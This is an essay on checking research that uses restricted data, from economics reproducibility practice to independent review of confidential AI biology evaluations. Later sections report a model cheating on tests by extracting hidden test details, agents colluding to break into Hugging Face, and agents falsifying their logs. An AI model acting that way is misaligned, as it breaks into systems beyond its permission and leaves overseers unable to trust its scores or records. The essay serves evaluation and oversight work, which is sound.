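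*An example of reproducibility checking when data is restricted-access*, published by the Data Editor, describes a case involving Pauline Leung and Christopher O'Leary's study of how unemployment insurance interacts with means-tested benefits. The study used administrative records from Michigan agencies. Applying for the records would have taken the laboratory a long time, so in 2019 it asked Leung and O'Leary whether they could add a third party to their research protocol. They put the laboratory in touch with a research associate at their institution, the Upjohn Institute, who had legal access to the records and had not worked on the study.

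The associate followed the written instructions and got slightly different numbers, typically at the third decimal place. The Data Editor's team traced the differences to the version of rdrobust, an add-on for the statistics program Stata. After discussions with the authors and the makers of rdrobust, the published files included the exact version used for the paper. The associate also suggested small changes to the README and programs to make the next rerun easier.

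The discrepancies were minor, but nobody could have known that from their size alone. A difference at the third decimal place may come from a harmless change in rounding or from a few records that one run included and the other left out, so someone has to trace the cause before dismissing the difference.

This replicator was independent of the project but worked at the same institution, and the Data Editor found the replicator through the authors. The rule allows this if the replicator discloses any conflicts of interest. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an employee from another team. That employee might do the rerun honestly, but readers would have good reason to prefer someone the developer does not employ.

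### When the Data Editor receives a copy

Some authors are allowed to give their restricted data to the AEA Data Editor, who may first sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to the Data Editor's *Using Restricted-Access Data*, laboratory staff put the files in a designated folder on a shared drive and do the whole rerun there. They must keep restricted files out of the online repository where they store the code. Before the paper goes forward to publication, they delete the data and confirm the deletion to the author in writing.

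This is simpler than CASD's method and needs no special infrastructure, but a copy leaves the custodian. One well-run laboratory is much easier to supervise than the hundreds of institutions that held copies of UK Biobank's data, but for a transcript containing part of a weapons protocol, using a temporary machine under the custodian's control seems clearly better than sending a copy out.

The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, revised in February 2026, still normally requires authors with confidential data to publish their code, document the source of the data, keep both data and code for at least five years, and give reasonable help to people who want to replicate the work. The Data Editor and the journal's editor can relax these duties in rare cases. Authors generally may not offer data "upon request" if they themselves approve the requests. An AI developer that decides who may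 see its own evaluation transcripts has the kind of control over access that this rule is meant to prevent.

Vilhuber (2023), in *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality*, drew on more than 1,000 reproducibility assessments to argue that confidential data are less of an obstacle than people assume. Hundreds or thousands of researchers could get access to most of these data, though the process is tedious, so a sceptical reader can eventually try the analysis herself. He sees a role for reproducibility services when few people will ever have access. Transcripts from biology evaluations would be an extreme case of such limited access, and one reviewer's rerun might be the only check outsiders ever hear about.

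### How many papers get a rerun

In an April 2026 talk, *Reproducibility and transparency in academia, and implications for statistical agencies*, Vilhuber reported that his team had reviewed about 3,000 articles since 2019 and run the code for about two-thirds of them. Confidentiality was not the only reason they did not run the rest. The association's *Papers and Proceedings*, for example, get only a cursory review.

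Outside replicators do a small part of this work. In *Best Practices for Reproducible Science*, a talk from April 2025, Vilhuber said they do about a dozen checks a year. His laboratory handles about 400 articles a year, so this is around 3 per cent. The figure excludes checks that used confidential data the Data Editor obtained directly.

The share of the association's papers that use confidential data is less clear. Vilhuber sorts restricted data into four grades by how hard they are to get. Requesting the easiest takes a few minutes and the answer comes within days, while the hardest may require a researcher to apply in person and have substantial funding, and the data may no longer exist. *Process Data from Reproducibility Service* (Vilhuber, 2025) describes the laboratory's log, which covers about 550 manuscripts from December 2024 to November 2025. The log has fields for access restrictions,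 outside validation and the reasons for any failure to reproduce a result. The documentation gives no totals for these fields, but an anonymised version of the log is available, so somebody could count them.

The number of reports is an indirect sign of how often the laboratory asks for changes. An undated tally by the Data Editor lists 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, or about 1.6 each. Most papers need no more than two rounds. Each report goes back to the authors with notes on what to improve, so many papers evidently need repairs before publication, even though their authors knew somebody would check them. A repair may be as small as adding a missing dataset citation.

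### What a rerun catches

Pérignon puts the success rate of reproducibility studies in economics and finance at between 14 and 52 per cent. He attributes most failures to missing code, data or information, and to bugs. The faults fall into four groups that need different repairs. Only the rdrobust example in this table is a documented case.

| Fault | What the reviewer sees | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
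| Missing code or instructions | The program stops, or nothing in it produces one of the tables | The author merged two files by hand and never wrote the step down | Add the step and run everything again |
| Wrong software version | The program runs, but some numbers differ slightly | The Michigan study ran with another version of rdrobust | Include the exact version with the code |
| Transcription error | The program's output is right, but the paper has a different number | The log has 0.27 and the table has 0.72 | Correct the paper |
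| Result that does not reproduce | The program runs in the right environment and gives a different answer | The author changed the sample after making the table | Find the cause, then correct the code or the finding |

Missing steps are common because authors rely on knowledge they have never written down. Pérignon, who has an interest as a founder of cascad, argues that people without this knowledge will notice the gaps soonest. He adds that authors often find typing errors and other mistakes while preparing their files for a verifier. Part of the benefit therefore comes before anyone runs the code, and a count of the errors the verifier finds would not include it.

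A result that does not reproduce is potentially the most serious fault, but the rerun may not show the cause. The reviewer knows only that the code and data she received do not produce the number in the paper. The author may have sent an old version of the program, or the finding may be wrong.

cascad saw how common such differences can be when it checked the work of 168 research teams in a project called Fincap. All the teams answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. When cascad ran their code on the raw data, it got exactly the same results only 52 per cent of the time. An exact match is a strict standard, and a difference like the one in the Michigan study would fail it. The other 48 per cent of results were therefore not necessarily wrong, but nobody could confirm them from the code and data alone.

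### A mistaken result that passes

Suppose the economist studying the minimum wage has records from ten small factories. Each had 20 workers before the wage went up. Afterwards nine still have 20, and the tenth did not return its form. The data file records the missing answer as 0, and the economist does not notice. Her code adds up the workers and divides by ten:

before: (10 × 20) / 10 = 20

after: (9 × 20 + 0) / 10 = 18

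A researcher reports that a higher minimum wage cut employment by 10 per cent. A reviewer runs her code on the same file, gets the same 10 per cent fall, from 20 to 18, and certifies the paper, even though the factories that replied had not lost any workers.

The reviewer has done the job correctly. Pérignon stresses that regenerating results is separate from judging a paper's scientific merit, which he leaves to editors and peer reviewers. A careful reviewer might spot the zero while reading the code or data, but the procedure doesn't require her to look for it. The peer reviewers can't see the data file. In an AI evaluation, a wrong answer key would pass the same way, because the scoring program would mark the same correct replies as wrong in both runs.

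A rerun also reveals little about analyses that the author tried and dropped. Economists use the term p-hacking for adjusting an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. *P-Hacking, Data Type and Data-Sharing Policy* (Brodeur, Cook and Neisser, 2022) examined 38,876 test statistics from 1,106 articles in leading economics journals and found that requiring authors to share their data at publication made no difference to the amount of p-hacking. The paper didn't study reruns, but data sharing may well have a similar limitation, since the final code and data can be in perfect order after ten discarded attempts. A record of every run, like OpenSAFELY's public log, would be more useful here.

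Finally, a rerun does not show whether somebody altered the data before the reviewer received them. Vilhuber describes a case at Harvard Business School in which somebody manipulated the data behind at least one article between collection and analysis. Code run on the altered file would reproduce the published result. He discusses having the survey company publish a checksum, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file does. A reviewer could then confirm that the author had analysed the data the company collected. He acknowledges that this would not prevent every kind of fraud.

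CASD has an advantage here because it gets the data from the body that produced them. In the pilot announcement, it described running the code on data identified by source, product and version, and the author cannot alter that copy. An AI developer usually produces the transcripts and also reports the results. Putting the transcripts and their checksums in escrow would help if the developer did it as soon as testing ended, before anyone had calculated a score, but not if the developer left out some sessions.

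### What could be rerun in an AI evaluation

Scoring would be the easiest part to check. A reviewer in an enclave could run the developer's program on the stored grades and confirm that it gives the published percentage. Exact agreement is a reasonable standard for this arithmetic.

Some of the code may be confidential. Vilhuber's talk covers this problem in American research on tax records, where researchers may not reveal the names of certain variables. He advises them to keep the secret values in a separate file and publish the main program with a template of that file containing placeholders. If they black out parts of the program by hand instead, the program no longer runs, and the next authorised person has to restore every missing line. An AI developer could put its answer key and its instructions for automated graders in the secret file. Outsiders could then read how the program combines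 the grades, and the reviewer could run the complete version.

Repeating the test itself would be harder. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the version it tested. An automated grader's scores can vary too. The reviewer would have to decide beforehand how large a difference to accept, perhaps by running the test several times and looking at the spread. If the published score was 40 per cent and her five runs gave between 38 and 43, she would have no reason to doubt it, but scores near 60 would need an explanation.

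## Independent reanalysis of restricted data

A reviewer who is allowed to question the economist's analysis as well as rerun it can look through the data on the ten small factories. He can notice that one factory's workforce went from 20 to 0 and ask whether it closed or just didn't reply. If he leaves that factory out, the 10 per cent fall in employment disappears. This kind of reanalysis can find mistakes that certification by rerun misses, but it takes more time and the reviewer has to be able to read the records.

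### How much research uses restricted data

In a sample of 158 articles published in the five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2023, over 48 per cent needed restricted data for at least some main findings (Fitzgerald, Fiala and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility and robustness of research conducted with administrative data*). The paper also cites work showing that the share of such papers has tripled or quadrupled in subfields of economics since 2000.

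Projects that check published work tend to skip papers that use restricted data. In *The Reproducibility of Economics Research*, Herbert, Kingi and colleagues (2021) had undergraduates try to reproduce articles from a journal that had required authors to share their data since its founding. They assessed 303 articles but could not attempt 98 because the data were confidential or proprietary. They attempted 162, reproducing 68 in full and 69 in part.

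*Replicating Research with Restricted Data* (2023), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, accepts that journals have good reason to publish papers without their restricted data, but points out that readers can then be less sure that the data exist.

Replications are rare even when anyone can download the data. Herbert and colleagues cite a count of 126,505 articles published in the top 50 economics journals between 1974 and 2014, of which 0.1 per cent were replications. A count in development economics was more encouraging. It found that 6.2 per cent of 1,138 empirical articles had been the subject of a replication, published or in draft.

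### What outsiders find when the data are open

The best baseline comes from the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, 2026) covers the first 110 articles it checked, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. All came from 12 prestigious journals that require authors to publish data and code. Some replication teams joined through the Institute's editors and others through "replication games", one-day events where three to five researchers from the same subfield check a paper chosen from a short list. Teams spent an average of 13 days on each paper.

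The teams first reran the original code and reproduced over 85 per cent of the published claims, not counting a wrong file path or a missing add-on as a failure. They then changed the analysis in ways they considered reasonable. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant (hard to explain by chance alone), 72 per cent stayed significant in the same direction. That rate depended on what the teams changed.

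| What the team changed | Example | Estimates tested | Still significant, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control variables | Adding one, or defining it differently | 973 | 78% |
| Explanatory variable | Allowing for how strong a treatment was | 160 | 78% |
| Estimation method | Adjusting how the analysis matches similar cases | 348 | 76% |
| Sample | Leaving out extreme values | 966 | 64% |
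| Outcome | Turning a scale into a yes-or-no measure | 96 | 45% |

The last figure comes from few estimates, but it is relevant to AI evaluations because someone has to decide how to calculate the score. A reviewer could, for example, count refusals separately from wrong answers or give partial credit for a protocol with one mistake. Readers would want to know if a developer's conclusion depended on one of those choices.

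A result can lose significance without being wrong. An estimate just above the cut-off can fall below it after a small change. The median re-estimated effect was 99 per cent of the published one, and only three studies lost all their significant results. Competent people also disagree about how to analyse the same data. According to the University of Groningen's *Large-scale study finds conclusions often diverge* (2026), 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses of data from 100 studies and frequently reached different conclusions. One contrary reanalysis is therefore weak evidence that the original author made a mistake.

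Coding errors are clearer evidence. Brodeur points out that teams with the data and code can find errors that ordinary peer review would miss, along with coding decisions that aren't described in the article.

It is hard to say whether restricted-data papers contain more or fewer errors than others. The Institute's sample leans towards public data, and Brodeur warns that it may give an optimistic upper bound on reproducibility. Almost every paper in the sample came with at least a cleaned dataset, so his finding that robustness was unrelated to data availability is weak evidence about papers whose readers get no data. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) found higher reproducibility in journals that require data sharing, though those journals may also be stricter in other ways.

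Across the 110 articles, more experienced teams found lower robustness. They may be better at finding weak points, or harder to satisfy. Either way, a custodian who admits only junior reviewers, or only friendly ones, may get a more favourable answer.

### Six papers from Dutch administrative records

In February 2026 the Institute for Replication and ODISSEI, a Dutch research infrastructure for the social sciences, held replication games on restricted data. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a plan for teams to spend three days on six papers that used microdata from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistical office. ZBW's *Replication Games* (2026), a notice for a talk by one of the organisers, confirms that the researchers worked in a secure environment.

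The organisers chose papers that ought to be easy to check. Each had appeared since 2020 in a top economics journal with a strong transparency policy, its code was available, and all its data were either in the Dutch enclave or public. Good results from these papers would be weak evidence about papers whose code is missing or whose data are spread across several custodians.

Bernasco, Moneva and Steenbeek (2026), all on the event's list of participants, reanalysed a study based on Dutch microdata in *A Comment on "Discontinuities in the age-victimisation profile"*. The study examined whether young people become more or less likely to be victims of crime when they gain new rights at 16 and 18, mainly access to drugs and motor vehicles. The three researchers identified five main claims in the study and reproduced its findings almost exactly.

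They then tested four of the claims by changing which offences counted. Two held up. The other two were strongest for property offences and did not hold for all other types. They concluded that the paper is highly reproducible and largely robust.

This paper would have passed a rerun and deserved its clean certificate. The reanalysis did not overturn the paper, but it showed that two of its claims apply more narrowly than they seemed to. An AI evaluation could easily need the same kind of correction. A finding that a model gives little help with "biology" might be true of planning an experiment but false of troubleshooting one, and a reviewer would have to regroup the questions to find out.

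The Institute for Replication lists published comments by other participants on papers about raising the retirement age, doctors' effect on their parents' health, and workers at firms that automate. So at least four teams got far enough with Dutch data to write up their work.

A reanalysis like this also depends on what the enclave has kept. If the enclave had deleted the old files, a reviewer who got a different answer might not be able to tell whether the author had made a mistake or the statistical office had since revised the data. Fitzgerald and colleagues expected any difficulties to point to improvements in the infrastructure, such as better version control. Statistics Netherlands' *Catalogue of services 2026* (2026) includes services for extending the life of a project's archive and reopening a closed project.

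### The Six Cities air pollution study

The best-known reanalysis of confidential data began as a political dispute. Harvard researchers had followed more than 8,000 adults and 14,000 children in six American cities for 14 to 16 years to study the health effects of air pollution. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds*, one of them, Douglas Dockery, went to Washington in 1997 to tell Congress that Harvard could not share the raw data because it had promised participants confidentiality. He was met by protesters in white lab coats who worked for an industry-backed group and carried signs demanding that Harvard release the data.

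Those who called for an independent reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study had a reasonable point, whatever their motives. The public had paid for the study, and it played a critical role in setting the US limit on fine particles. Krewski, Burnett and colleagues (2005) recall in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study, Part I* that the Environmental Protection Agency, industry and non-governmental organisations all called for one.

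The Health Effects Institute, a research organisation that studies pollution from motor vehicles, took on the job and published *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) three years after the hearing. The project also covered the larger American Cancer Society study. According to the institute's website, a team led by Daniel Krewski worked in two stages. It first audited a sample of the original data and recalculated the published figures. It then tried other models of the risk to see whether the findings depended on the original researchers' choices.

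Unlike a rerun, an audit compares entries in a data file with the forms they came from. An audit would have caught the zero in the factory data, because the auditor would have found no form for that entry. For an AI evaluation, the reviewer would draw a random sample of transcripts, grade them herself and compare her grades with those in the developer's file.

The sample need not be large if errors are common. Suppose one grade in 20 is wrong. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains no wrong grade at all is

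0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

so the reviewer would find at least one about 95 times in 100. If only one grade in 200 is wrong, the chance of finding none rises to 0.995^60, or about 0.74. A small audit is therefore good at finding a careless grader but poor at finding a single wrong answer key, unless that key affects many transcripts.

The Six Cities case also shows that a custodian can allow a thorough reanalysis without publishing the data. But few studies have a national air quality standard depending on them, and Harvard faced far more pressure than most authors ever will.

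### Waiting longer than the work takes

Getting access to restricted data can take much longer than checking a paper. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *ReLEAF*, cite access times of 8 to 15 months at three UK providers of health data, and a cross-European study in which researchers could expect to wait about six months for a permit and another six for the data. The UK figures come from Macnair, Love and colleagues (2021), in *Accessing routinely collected health data to improve clinical trials*. Access for a reanalysis might be quicker if the custodian had already prepared the dataset for the original authors, or slower if nobody had planned for a second team.

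Eight months is roughly 170 working days, so a team that waited that long and then worked as fast as the average team in the 110-article project would spend about 13 days waiting for each day of work. A researcher starting a new multi-year study can tolerate that delay more easily, because she can work on other parts of the study while she waits and has a paper of her own at the end. Slow approval therefore discourages checks more than new research, even if the custodian treats both applications alike.

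A wait of 8 to 15 months would often be too long for AI evaluations. The developer may have replaced the model by then, so a reanalysis showing that its safety tests were faulty would come too late to affect how anyone used it.

Some of the entry conditions are daunting in other ways. In 2023 the Institute for Replication offered up to $5,000 for a replication of most papers on a list that, according to Economist Writing Every Day, had more than 100 entries using restricted data. The list itself, by the Institute for Replication (2023), notes what a replicator would need:

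- For a study of opioid dependence, she must become an investigator at the US veterans' health service or find one to sponsor her.
- For a study of tax refunds, she can use the tax records only inside the office that holds them.
- For a study of wildfire costs, she needs data from a private company, and without them much of the code won't run.
- For a study of how friends influence purchases, she must ask Facebook. The process may take several months and include extensive background checks.

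The Facebook case is the closest to an AI developer's position. The contact for access has a company email address and is also one of the paper's authors. Facebook may handle access requests fairly, but a critic must first contact someone whose work she wants to check.

Some custodians are less demanding. On the same list, European survey data on income take about eight weeks to obtain. A Swedish government institute generally lets researchers in the European Union use its data for replication, though it decides each case individually.

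That Swedish provision matters because ordinary approval rules may favour new questions. For instance, work on US Census data has to benefit the Census Bureau. An applicant proposing to measure something new can explain the benefit more easily than one who wants to repeat somebody else's regression, although finding an error in the data would also help the Bureau. Custodians could make clear that reanalysis qualifies by listing verification as an approved purpose.

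### Little reward for checking

Money is a smaller obstacle than time. In *Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis*, Brodeur, Sung and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate of $365 for the average reproduction at ten leading economics journals, and calculate about $750 per paper from the American Economic Association's budget. These figures are for reruns, whereas a reanalysis inside an enclave would take more work and might involve access fees. Even so, the Institute's $5,000 is a small sum for a university or an AI company.

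Rewarding researchers for reproducing studies is a harder problem. Journals seldom publish reproductions, and students who do them for coursework usually leave no public record, so any errors they find often stay uncorrected. Reproducers who want to publish have a strong incentive to emphasise whatever contradicts the original paper. The original authors are typically more senior, and some people suspect them of using their status to discourage criticism. Authors also gain little from making their work easy to check, since Herbert and colleagues found that reproducible papers were not cited more often.

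These incentives distort the published record in both directions. Reanalyses that confirm a result may never appear, and a junior researcher may keep quiet about an error made by someone who could later review her job application. The Institute for Replication tries to counter this by offering its replicators co-authorship of a joint paper whatever they find, and by telling them to test the claims rather than to try to disprove them.

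A biosecurity specialist reviewing an AI developer's evaluations has a reason to soften her criticism if she hopes to work for the developer or keep her access to its transcripts. Guaranteeing her right to publish her findings would help, as would pay that does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

### Access on paper and scrutiny in practice

Even if as many researchers could get access to confidential data as Vilhuber believes, access doesn't give them a reason to check a paper, and the evidence suggests that access alone leads to little scrutiny.

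In both cases, somebody organised the reanalysis. For the Dutch papers, two institutions chose the studies, recruited the teams and set a date. For the Six Cities study, a regulator, an industry and campaigners all wanted an answer, and an outside organisation was willing to run the project. The paper about doctors' parents was on the Institute's list in September 2023, with up to $5,000 on offer, but participants in the Dutch event published a comment on it only in 2026.

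Even if an AI developer lets vetted outsiders apply to examine its biology transcripts, years could pass without anyone testing its conclusions. To ensure that someone does, the custodian or a funder would need to commission a reanalysis. They could approve a few experienced reviewers before testing begins, pay them for a fixed number of weeks, and have them start the day the developer publishes its model report.

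## What reading evaluation materials has revealed

Reviewers have published what they found in the test items, grading programs or transcripts behind the scores in several AI evaluations. Most of these evaluations tested coding or mathematics, but the findings give some idea of what a review of biology materials might reveal.

### Coding tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers widely used to show how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a real issue in an open-source project. The model gets a description of the issue and the existing code, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removing the faulty ones.

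By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138:

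- In 35.5 per cent, the tests insisted on details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered two more.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

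OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If a model could not fairly pass any of those, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, and models scoring 81 per cent would have little room to improve.

Some models did pass such problems, apparently because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned an option that the tests required but the description left out. The option appeared in the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all could reproduce details of some problems or solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

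OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The pass rate of leading models on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks for two closer reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks. In the other, conducted separately, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

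The estimate does not count any faults that the filter missed in the other 445 tasks. It also implies that the best model passed many broken tasks, because a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70 per cent. Some of the broken tests were too lax and accepted incomplete fixes. For 9.4 per cent of all tasks, "too lax" was the label the engineers chose most often, and for the agents the figure was 4.1 per cent.

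In a biology evaluation, errors that lower the score are more worrying than errors that raise it, so a reviewer with little time should probably start with the items the model failed, as OpenAI did in its first audit. This approach would miss most of the lax grading. The number of readers is a harder problem. Six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, which makes more than 800 separate readings. That was harmless for public code, but each extra reader of a hazardous protocol is another person who may remember it.

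### A mathematics test with private questions

FrontierMath is closer to a confidential biology evaluation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected several hundred very hard problems from mathematicians and has published only twelve of them. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it, and other readers can't check the answer key.

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before Epoch AI used it. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that by June it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together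 42 per cent of the original 350.

Some of the corrections may have been minor, but the earlier figure of 1 in 20 was far too low. An evaluator's own estimate of its error rate can therefore be badly wrong, even when expert reviewers check a random sample. AI assistance seems to have helped here, and having a model do the first pass could reduce the number of people who have to read hazardous items.

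According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a brief digest of Epoch's posts, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. That is reassuring for someone who wants to know which model is best at mathematics, but it would be less so for a biology evaluation, where a developer may compare a score with a fixed danger threshold. If a faulty answer key lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same, but a model that should cross the threshold may fall below it.

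### One set of transcripts and three scores

METR, the evaluation organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

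The result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Scoring of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, but based this on long-term trends and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

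A rerun could confirm any one of the three numbers without showing that the other two were possible. Someone has to look at what the model did, and then decide what the test is meant to measure. In biology, for example, a model with internet access might find the published answer to a question instead of working it out. That would spoil a test of the model's own knowledge, but it might be a legitimate success in a test of how much help an attacker could get, since the model could run the same search for an attacker.

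METR had access to the model's raw written reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR says that it and OpenAI informally understood this review to be about confidentiality, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

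### Six days with the records of an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

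The three investigators had to work at OpenAI's premises, at first for two days. They raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together and noted that the records were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more material, bringing their time there to six days. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. A custodian of biology materials should expect similar requests, because reviewers often can't tell what is missing until they start work.

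METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI ran its own inquiry. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and OpenAI had such influence here.

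The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents missed a large amount of data for a draft chart and invented differences between two datasets. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have detected them. It checked what it could by hand and thinks it could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Answers to a biology question-and-answer test may be short enough for people to read in full, but transcripts of long sessions in which a model uses tools would not be.

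Agents had also falsified some of the records, disguising some of the commands they ran in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out that an agent had altered or deleted logs without leaving a trace. Putting transcripts in escrow straight after a test would not solve this, because agents can falsify a record while the test is running. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign of any removals.

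METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the public version, and METR included marked paraphrases of others. The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that it made some judgement calls with the aim of not discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

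According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a more thorough investigation would require steps such as running all the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Transcripts alone show what a model did but often leave it unclear why it did so.

### Reviews of unredacted risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that estimate the danger from its models and explain its reasoning. METR has reviewed some of these reports with access to nonpublic material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts of a report about whether models might sabotage the people using them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model and found the evidence generally clear, but identified some places where more analysis would help.

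The next review, by METR (2026) in May 2026, was more critical. It examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about use of the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR also objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and noted that the argument left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate the work.

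METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review is useful even though it did not overturn the conclusion, because readers now know which evidence they can rely on.

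None of these three reviews assessed biological risk, which Anthropic covers in separate sections of the February 2026 report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, which also covers biological weapons.

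### Errors that a rerun would miss

A rerun of the scoring would have exposed few of these problems.

| Error | Where it occurred | Would a rerun expose it? | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail on some computers | The original SWE-bench | Yes, on a different set-up | Anyone able to run the code |
| Missing answer counted as negative | Anthropic's survey | Only if the reviewer recounts the original answers | A careful reader |
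| Model exploits the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Someone who knows the test's rules and examines the transcripts |
| Tests too strict or too lax | Both newer SWE-bench sets | No | An experienced programmer |
| Faulty problem or answer | FrontierMath | Usually not | A mathematician, perhaps with AI help |

The survey error resembles the factory's failure to return its form, and a reviewer can compare the total with the original answers without special knowledge. But judging whether a test rejects a good solution takes expertise. In biology, the reviewer might have to know whether a different temperature or reagent would also work.

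These cases can't show how often each kind of error occurs. OpenAI and Epoch set out to find faulty items, so faulty items dominate their results.

### What is known about biology

The error rates from coding and mathematics may not hold for biology, where the true rate could be higher or lower. SWE-bench Pro borrows many of its tests from software projects, whose programmers wrote them to check one specific change. FrontierMath contains problems that can take a specialist days. Biologists often write questions specially for an evaluation, which should avoid some of the mismatches in the coding tests. But the right answer to a biology question may depend on laboratory conditions, and competent specialists may disagree about it.

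In one documented biology case, the answer format concealed o3's improvement on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Rerunning OpenAI's original scoring would not have exposed this problem.

In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) says the organisation tried out some AI-written protocols in a laboratory rather than only reading them. Laboratory testing can settle whether a protocol works when graders disagree, but it is slow and would be unacceptable for the most dangerous protocols. Cai gives no figures for faulty questions or grades.

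SecureBio promises to publish corrections if it finds errors in its reports, and developers have no authority to remove unfavourable results from them. It keeps some questions entirely to itself and compares models' scores on them with scores on the questions it shares. For its other private tests, it gives developers summary scores but withholds the solutions so that they can't train a model to pass. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that if a developer suspects an answer key is faulty, only SecureBio or a reviewer it admits can check it. An evaluator that holds its own answer keys may therefore need an enclave as much as a developer does.

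Outside reading would probably help most with evaluations that are not benchmarks. Epoch AI found that benchmarks made up around 40 per cent of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50 per cent in OpenAI's and 80 per cent in Google DeepMind's. Readers could usually look at example questions from the benchmarks, but Epoch thought there was too little information about the other evaluations to tell what the measured performance meant.

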